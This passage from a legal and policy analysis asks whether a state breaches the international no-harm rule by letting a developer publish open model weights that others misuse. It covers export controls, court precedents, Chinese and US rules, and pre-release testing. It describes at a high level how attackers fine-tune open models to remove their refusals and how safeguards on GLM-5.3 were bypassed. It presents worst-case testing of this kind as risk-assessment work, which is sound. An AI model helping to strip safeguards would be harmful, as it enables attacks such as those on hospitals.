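Governments have some options even after publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing hardware. The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. It is meant to limit the training of advanced models, so it would do little to stop a gang in State B from renting a few dozen processors to run a model it had already downloaded.

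### Encryption code, gun files and a flu paper

Courts have dealt with similar disputes since the 1990s, when the United States controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

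This decision has no force as precedent, although people often cite it as settling the matter. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The panel's reasoning would also be hard to apply to weights. The panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of weights for that purpose. It also stressed that much software is not expressive.

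In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for making a pistol on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department, citing arms export rules, told the group to remove them, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed up on other sites. The group sued, and in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) an appeals court voted two to one against suspending the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that any files the group posted in the meantime would remain available permanently, even if it later lost.

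The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow the files online. Several American states sued and blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, which wrote an exception into § 734.7. Files ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, stay under export control even when posted online. An injunction delayed the change for such files until an appeals court lifted it in 2021.

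This exception is the best American precedent for C. It shows that the United States can treat posting a file as an export when the file lets a machine do something dangerous without much skill from the user. Model weights, like these files, are ready for a machine to run. But the exception covers a narrow class of files, all used to make firearms, whereas a general-purpose model mostly produces harmless text and code.

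The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam to get an export licence before sending a manuscript to the American journal *Science*. The manuscript described altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared that June. A court in Haarlem upheld the requirement in 2013, ruling that the exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain did not apply. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

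The exemption for published material clearly covers what is already public, but the Dutch case suggests that a government may still claim control over the act of publication. For model weights, publication is the only step at which control could affect every copy.

### China's draft controls

China has drafted rules that make a similar distinction. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

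The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access Lutnick's order cut off.

| Measure | Foreign use of a hosted model | Private weights sent abroad | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Not covered | Licence for the most powerful models | Exempt |
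| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Licence for every foreign user | Licence | Not at issue, since Anthropic had not published the weights |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Not covered | Covered if the technology is listed | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for other open-source exports |

If the final list keeps these terms, a Chinese developer might need permission to publish a new model that uses a listed technology, even if permission is easy to get. It would then be hard for China to argue that publishing weights is outside export control. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

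China probably did not need a new law to stop a release. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing weights by legal or other means. He inferred that officials had not seen publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping had encouraged "open source and openness" but called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

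### How a receiving state has reacted

American companies now use many Chinese open models, so the United States has had reason to object to their release. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this use, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

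These proposals would restrict what Americans use, and they do not depend on China having broken any duty by allowing the releases. The chairs were also more worried about dependence on Chinese models than about a criminal in a third country downloading one. Other American officials have threatened stronger action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. But a contributor to Tech Policy Press described the proposed restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. That complaint is about copying, so it gives C no example of a government invoking the no-harm rule against a release.

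### What export practice proves about custom

A can cite the practice of dozens of states, which have exempted published material from export controls for decades. The United States kept the exemption when it first controlled the export of model weights, and China proposes to keep one for material that is already public. A would argue that states would not have exempted publication if they believed they had to prevent harm from it.

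Customary law, however, depends on states' reasons as well as their conduct, and the reasons here are mostly domestic. The American exclusion protects free speech, and BIS left open weights out of the Diffusion Rule after weighing costs and benefits. Webster attributes China's tolerance of open releases largely to what China gains from them, such as foreign users and a challenge to expensive American models. None of these reasons is a claim that a state may ignore serious harm to its neighbours. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to infer a rule from how rarely states had prosecuted in such cases, because their restraint would have counted only if they had felt legally bound to it. C can likewise argue that when states choose not to require a licence for publication, this does not show that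 they believe international law leaves them free to do nothing.

But A does not have to prove such a freedom, because C is the one claiming that the no-harm rule extends to open-weight releases. C cannot point to a settled practice of treating them as dangerous exports. The exemptions are strong evidence against a duty to license every release, but much weaker evidence against a duty to take care over an unusually dangerous one, because governments have made exceptions or claimed control when a publication worried them enough, as they did with gun files and the flu paper.

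Export laws are more useful to C for showing that A had reasonable measures available. Lutnick's letter ended access to two models worldwide within hours. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the government does its own assessments of the risks of frontier models. If A's officials had said the same, C would quote them as evidence that A knew about the risks and had the power to act.

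A could reply that the order rested on a doubtful legal theory, and that a court might have struck down a similar order against publication. That would not fully excuse A, because under Article 3 of the State Responsibility Articles, a state's own law does not decide whether it has breached international law. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain could not rely on gaps in its statutes. But constitutional protection for speech could affect which measures were reasonable, since a short delay for testing restricts speech much less than a ban does.

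A would be in the most difficult position if it had treated two similar models differently. Suppose it cut off foreign access to a hosted model in June because of the model's hacking ability, then in July allowed another company to publish the weights of a model that scored as well on the same tests. A could no longer say that it lacked the power to act or that it thought the danger trivial. It might cite its policy on speech or competition to explain the difference, but that would not show that the published model was less dangerous to C's hospitals.

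## What a careful government would have to do

State A's power to stop a release counts against it only if a careful government would have used that power. Premises 4 and 5 of State C's argument address this by covering what A knew and what reasonable measures it could have taken. Most of the useful measures have to be taken before the upload, so a court would look mainly at what A's officials knew in the weeks before it and what they did about it.

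### How a government learns of the risk

The most damaging evidence against A would be a test result from its own institute. AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so a court would probably treat their findings as known to the state, even if the responsible minister never read them.

Another government can also supply the warning. According to Forkast, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. That was enough time for Chinese officials to read its findings on K3's hacking ability and weak safeguards and ask the company to wait. The estimate of K3's overall ability had a wider margin of error because it relied on a single benchmark, according to TechInformed. If the two institutes had sent their findings to Beijing as a formal complaint, China would have been in much the same position as Britain when American diplomats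 complained about the *Alabama*.

Developers usually learn of a model's dangerous abilities before governments do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed its next model's hacking ability rising steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. A government that requires developers to report such findings will hear about them in time. If A had no such rule, C would argue that A should have known anything it could have learned by simply asking the company.

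Evidence about earlier models is the weakest of these sources. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out three months later and solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A government that judged the new model by the old one's score would have missed most of the new model's hacking ability. Earlier results can show that a new model needs testing, but they can't show how well it will perform.

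A model that passes its tests may still be dangerous. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged it could not rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This uncertainty does not make A responsible for every danger that tests miss. If A made a competent attempt to find out whether the model was dangerous and found nothing alarming, C will have trouble establishing premise 4.

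### Testing the model as a misuser might alter it

If A tested only the version that the developer plans to publish, it would learn little about the running case, because the gang removed the model's refusals before using it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a more realistic test, which OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could. They first taught it to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable, and then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They had in mind a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

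The altered model beat o3, the company's hosted model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology or hacking.

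Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. They probably overestimated the increase, because they did not give the rival models the same extra training.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. The evaluator METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it had to submit its account of the review to the company for approval. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The review also left out better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version.

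A could require all this by law. The developer would need staff time, a few weeks' delay, and roughly the computing budget it expects an attacker to have. A company that has just trained a leading model can afford that, but a university laboratory often cannot, so A would have good reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models. A would also want its own institute to run or check the tests, since the developer has a stake in the result.

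### Capability thresholds

Test results are much more useful if someone has decided in advance which results would stop a release. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. If A had relied on a company's secret threshold, it could not show a court that the model had met a sensible standard.

An ability that would be tolerable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes three zones, in which developers publish low-risk models freely, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and suspend the release of any that cross a red line. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3.

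Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand the harm. A may set its threshold with its own hospitals in mind, but the no-harm rule concerns the risk to C. If C's hospitals run older software and have fewer security staff, a model that A considers tolerable at home could still pose a significant risk there.

Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. A fixed threshold would provide one. If A sets the threshold too low, it will block useful models, and if it sets it too high, the tests will rarely lead to action.

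### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model from the start. Light filtering of the training data seems to do little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as you would expect from its general ability.

Stricter filtering has worked better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on filtered text was ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which undoing such a filter took retraining on up to 305 million tokens (fragments of text). That is a small amount, since large models are originally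 trained on trillions of tokens, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A well-organised group could probably manage that much retraining, but most opportunists would not try.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a method that suppresses unwanted knowledge during training. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Recovering the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much retraining data as after filtering alone. However, their model had a billion weights and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so A could not assume that the method would work as well on a leading model. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

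Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model by giving it the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

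Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. This gives China a better defence for K3.1 Pro than general scores do, because attackers could already download a model slightly better at this kind of hacking. Moonshot's filtering also shows that the company measured the danger and tried to reduce it. But a model that still solves four tasks in five can do a lot of damage, so a careful official who saw those figures would have asked what else was necessary.

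### Early access, notice and refusal

Early access lets defenders use a model before the public can, so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights last. This staged release was valuable because it gave defenders extra time. The open version still did not have strong safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues found simple ways around them.

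The delay helps C only if software makers fix the weaknesses and C's hospitals install the fixes before the weights come out. Hospitals often cannot update medical equipment quickly. A would also have to decide who counts as a defender, and a list of mostly large American or Chinese companies would leave out many of the people who need help most. The developer loses sales during the delay and may see a rival publish first.

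Under Article 8 of the Prevention Articles, if an assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for a response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. This procedure suits a project such as a dam better than the release of a model, because AISI put the gap between open and hosted models at 4 to 7 months, and a six-month wait could double it.

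A could instead send a confidential summary of its test results to other countries' cybersecurity agencies a few weeks before the release. This would take little effort, and C would learn which systems to repair first. The main drawback is that some recipients also run hacking operations and might use the information to attack others.

Refusal is the surest way to stop A's own developer from publishing, but it also gives up the most benefits. A careful government would use it when the possible harm is very grave, attackers have no equivalent model, and weaker measures would leave too much risk. Even then, A could let the developer offer the model on its own servers, which would preserve many of the benefits and let the developer cut off abusers.

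### What a government can do after release

The copies are permanent, but A can still make it harder for unskilled attackers to use them. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that ordinary users need no expertise. A could order hosting sites on its territory to remove such versions and ask other governments to do the same. Developers can embed identifying marks in the weights to make altered copies easier to trace, although a skilled user can remove the marks too. Removal orders would not stop the gang in the running case if it altered the model on its own, and broad orders could obstruct legitimate safety research.

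A could also warn C about the kinds of attack to expect. Developers can look for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, and A could pass what they find to C's cybersecurity agency.

A could start helping C's hospitals before any attack. It could send specialists to look for weaknesses, or pay for the hospitals to use a stronger hosted model to find them. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, supporters of open weights argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers have. If A accepts that argument as a reason to allow the release, it should also consider whether C's hospitals have the computers and staff to use the model.

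### What states require or endorse

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. As Gomes notes, the law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can contest the presumption.

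The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. According to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025.

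The Act does not generally require a provider to get permission before a release. Someone who removes a model's refusals with very little computing also falls below the threshold at which a modifier takes on a provider's duties. The Act defines systemic risk by effects on the Union's market, so it is not designed to protect hospitals elsewhere. C could still cite the Act as evidence that governments can require developers to test open models.

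The United States has no comparable federal requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to submit reports, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The federal standards agency offers voluntary guidance. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not to withhold a dangerous model. Cheung and Wang wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (August 2026) that the United States had no legal tools for regulating published weights. Export controls might give the government more power in the hours before an upload, but their use for this purpose is untested.

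China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system, in which developers would publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. If China adopts this system, it will come close to licensing open-weight release. A Chinese standards committee has also urged developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users which uses are prohibited.

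The American and Chinese governments may soon change their policies. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that both had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. However, the American plan was meant to protect investment in American models, so it gives C little evidence of a duty to prevent harm abroad.

On 23 July 2026 the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including China and the United States, endorsed a joint statement (The News International, *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, 2026). The statement encourages members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). APEC repeated the sentence in its statement on AI the next day.

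The statement only encourages, does not define "strong security assurance", and acknowledges that members have different approaches to AI policy, so it gives weak support to C's preferred reading of it as a promise to test models before release. "Strong security assurance" could also mean protecting the software itself from tampering, rather than preventing its misuse in other countries. By Forkast's dates, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came on the same day as the statement. Moonshot published the weights four days later, and the statement gave other APEC members no procedure for objecting.

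### Whether there is an accepted standard

Governments have no common standard for which models to test, what score is too high or how long to delay a release. The AI Act comes closest, but other countries have not adopted its rules, and the APEC statement is too vague. The company frameworks are voluntary. C therefore cannot claim that A broke an accepted international rule on how to release a model.

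But due diligence does not depend on such a rule. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can also help to determine what diligence requires. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court let each state decide what an environmental impact assessment must contain, but required an assessment before any project that might do significant damage across a border. If a court applied the same approach to AI, A could choose its own tests, within reason, but would find it much harder to defend having no tests for a model that it had reason to think was among the most capable.

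Agreement is also growing that developers should examine such models before release. European law requires it, China seems to be moving towards it, and OpenAI and Z.AI have done it. A few companies' conduct shows that the measure is practical, though it does not create customary law. The evidence for a duty to filter training data or notify every state is much weaker. Filtering barely worked for gpt-oss and had a limited effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking, and C cannot point to any established practice of notifying other states before a release.

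### The case for release

Most countries cannot train a leading model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters, and China about 15%. Open weights let other countries run a model on local computers and adapt it to their languages, without sending sensitive data to a foreign company. A hospital in C might want to use A's model for this reason.

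Openness also supports research, because some safety research requires direct access to the weights and outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly when they have the model. The OECD's *AI openness* adds that open models lower the cost of starting an AI company. A Brookings article argues that banning Chinese open models would weaken American firms' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. These are good arguments against a ban, but they do not show that a month of testing would do much damage to research or competition.

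Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.3 to investigate an attack. But a defender gains little from a model it cannot afford to run, and C's hospitals may not have anyone to operate one.

Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unapproved services or foreign providers, where nobody can supervise their use. Little of the evidence for this concerns criminals. Gomes also expects fewer people to switch if governments offer supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A government could offer such access to researchers and poorer countries while it delayed a dangerous release. This would not fully replace open weights, because users would still depend on a provider that could cut them off.

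### How Article 10 weighs these interests

The Prevention Articles let states take such benefits into account. Article 9 requires the state of origin and the affected state to consult, at either's request, and to seek a solution based on an equitable balance of interests. Article 10 lists factors for them to consider, without ranking them:

- the degree of risk, and the means available to prevent the harm, reduce the risk or repair the damage
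- the importance of the activity, including its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the affected state
- the risk to the environment, and the means of preventing or repairing damage to it
- how far the two states are prepared to share the costs of prevention
- whether the activity would remain economically viable with those costs, and whether the operator could carry it out elsewhere, by other means, or replace it with something else
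- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities, and those in comparable regional or international practice

The second factor mentions advantages for the state of origin, but the list of factors is not exhaustive, so A could also cite benefits to poorer countries and to C itself. C would probably rely most on the fifth factor. If the developer could serve most users through a hosted model, A would have to explain what the remaining users gained from open weights and why that was worth the risk.

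The last factor could count against C. If C lets its own developers publish equally capable models without any tests, it can hardly insist that A refuse a similar release. A's greater resources might still justify expecting more of A, but C would need to explain why the standards differ.

These factors guide consultations between the two states, and they do not permit A to cause harm just because the total benefits are large enough. If the consultations fail, A may go ahead, but it must still take C's interests into account, and C keeps its legal rights. Weighing the factors is most useful for choosing between measures. It could justify six weeks of early access instead of a permanent refusal, for example, but it would not justify ignoring a serious risk because the model was popular. The Articles probably do not cover deliberate misuse of a release, so C would have to persuade a court to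 borrow this approach when applying customary law.

### An ordinary model

Suppose first that the developer in A publishes a general assistant that is much worse at hacking than the best open models. A requires a short comparison with those models, and the comparison shows nothing unusual. The gang in B then uses the assistant to write convincing emails that trick hospital staff in C into revealing their passwords.

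A has not breached its duty, because other models could have written the emails just as well, and A had no reason to expect anything worse. Delaying the release would have inconvenienced many people without protecting C's hospitals. Even if A had not compared the model with others, C would have a weak case as long as A had good reason to think the model was ordinary. In the 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court held that Nicaragua did not need a full assessment before dredging the river, because the work posed no risk of significant harm across the border.

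### A strong cyber model released after testing

In the second version, A's institute removes the model's refusals and has it attack a simulated hospital network. The model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, compared with 10 for the best open model. A has the developer remove hacking material from the training data and retrain the model, which lowers the figure to 30. A then gives makers of hospital software six weeks of early access, sends the results to C's cybersecurity agency and allows the release. Two months later, the gang gets in through a weakness because C's hospitals had not installed the software maker's fix.

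A probably met its duty, even though patients died. It looked for the danger, reduced it and gave C a real chance to prepare. C's best argument is that 30 successes is still three times as many as the best open model managed, and that A could have kept the model hosted for longer. This argument might succeed if A knew that most of C's hospitals could not install the fixes within six weeks, but it is less likely to if early access had removed most of the weaknesses the model could exploit.

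If A had seen the first result and still approved the release, C would have a much stronger case, because A would have known of a specific and serious risk and used none of the several affordable ways to reduce it. C would argue that a government that avoided testing should be treated no more leniently, but that argument would fail if the court required actual knowledge of the risk.

### A model released despite an official warning

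In the last version, A's institute warns the government in writing that the model would give novices substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and that no open model offers similar help. It adds that attackers could easily remove the model's refusals. It recommends keeping the model hosted until the developer has retrained it on filtered data. The ministry has the legal power to stop the release but lets it go ahead because a foreign competitor is about to launch a product. A group in B uses the model to make the virus and causes an outbreak in C.

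This is the strongest of C's three cases on knowledge and on reasonable measures. A's own experts had given it a specific warning, the possible harm was very grave, and a postponement would have done far less harm than an epidemic. The benefits of openness do not help A's case much, since most researchers and companies could have used the hosted model in the meantime. If the institute's tests were uncertain, as A might argue, that was a reason to do more tests before the upload.

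C would still have to show that the no-harm rule covers a release that others deliberately misuse. To recover compensation, it would also have to show that A's failure caused the outbreak.
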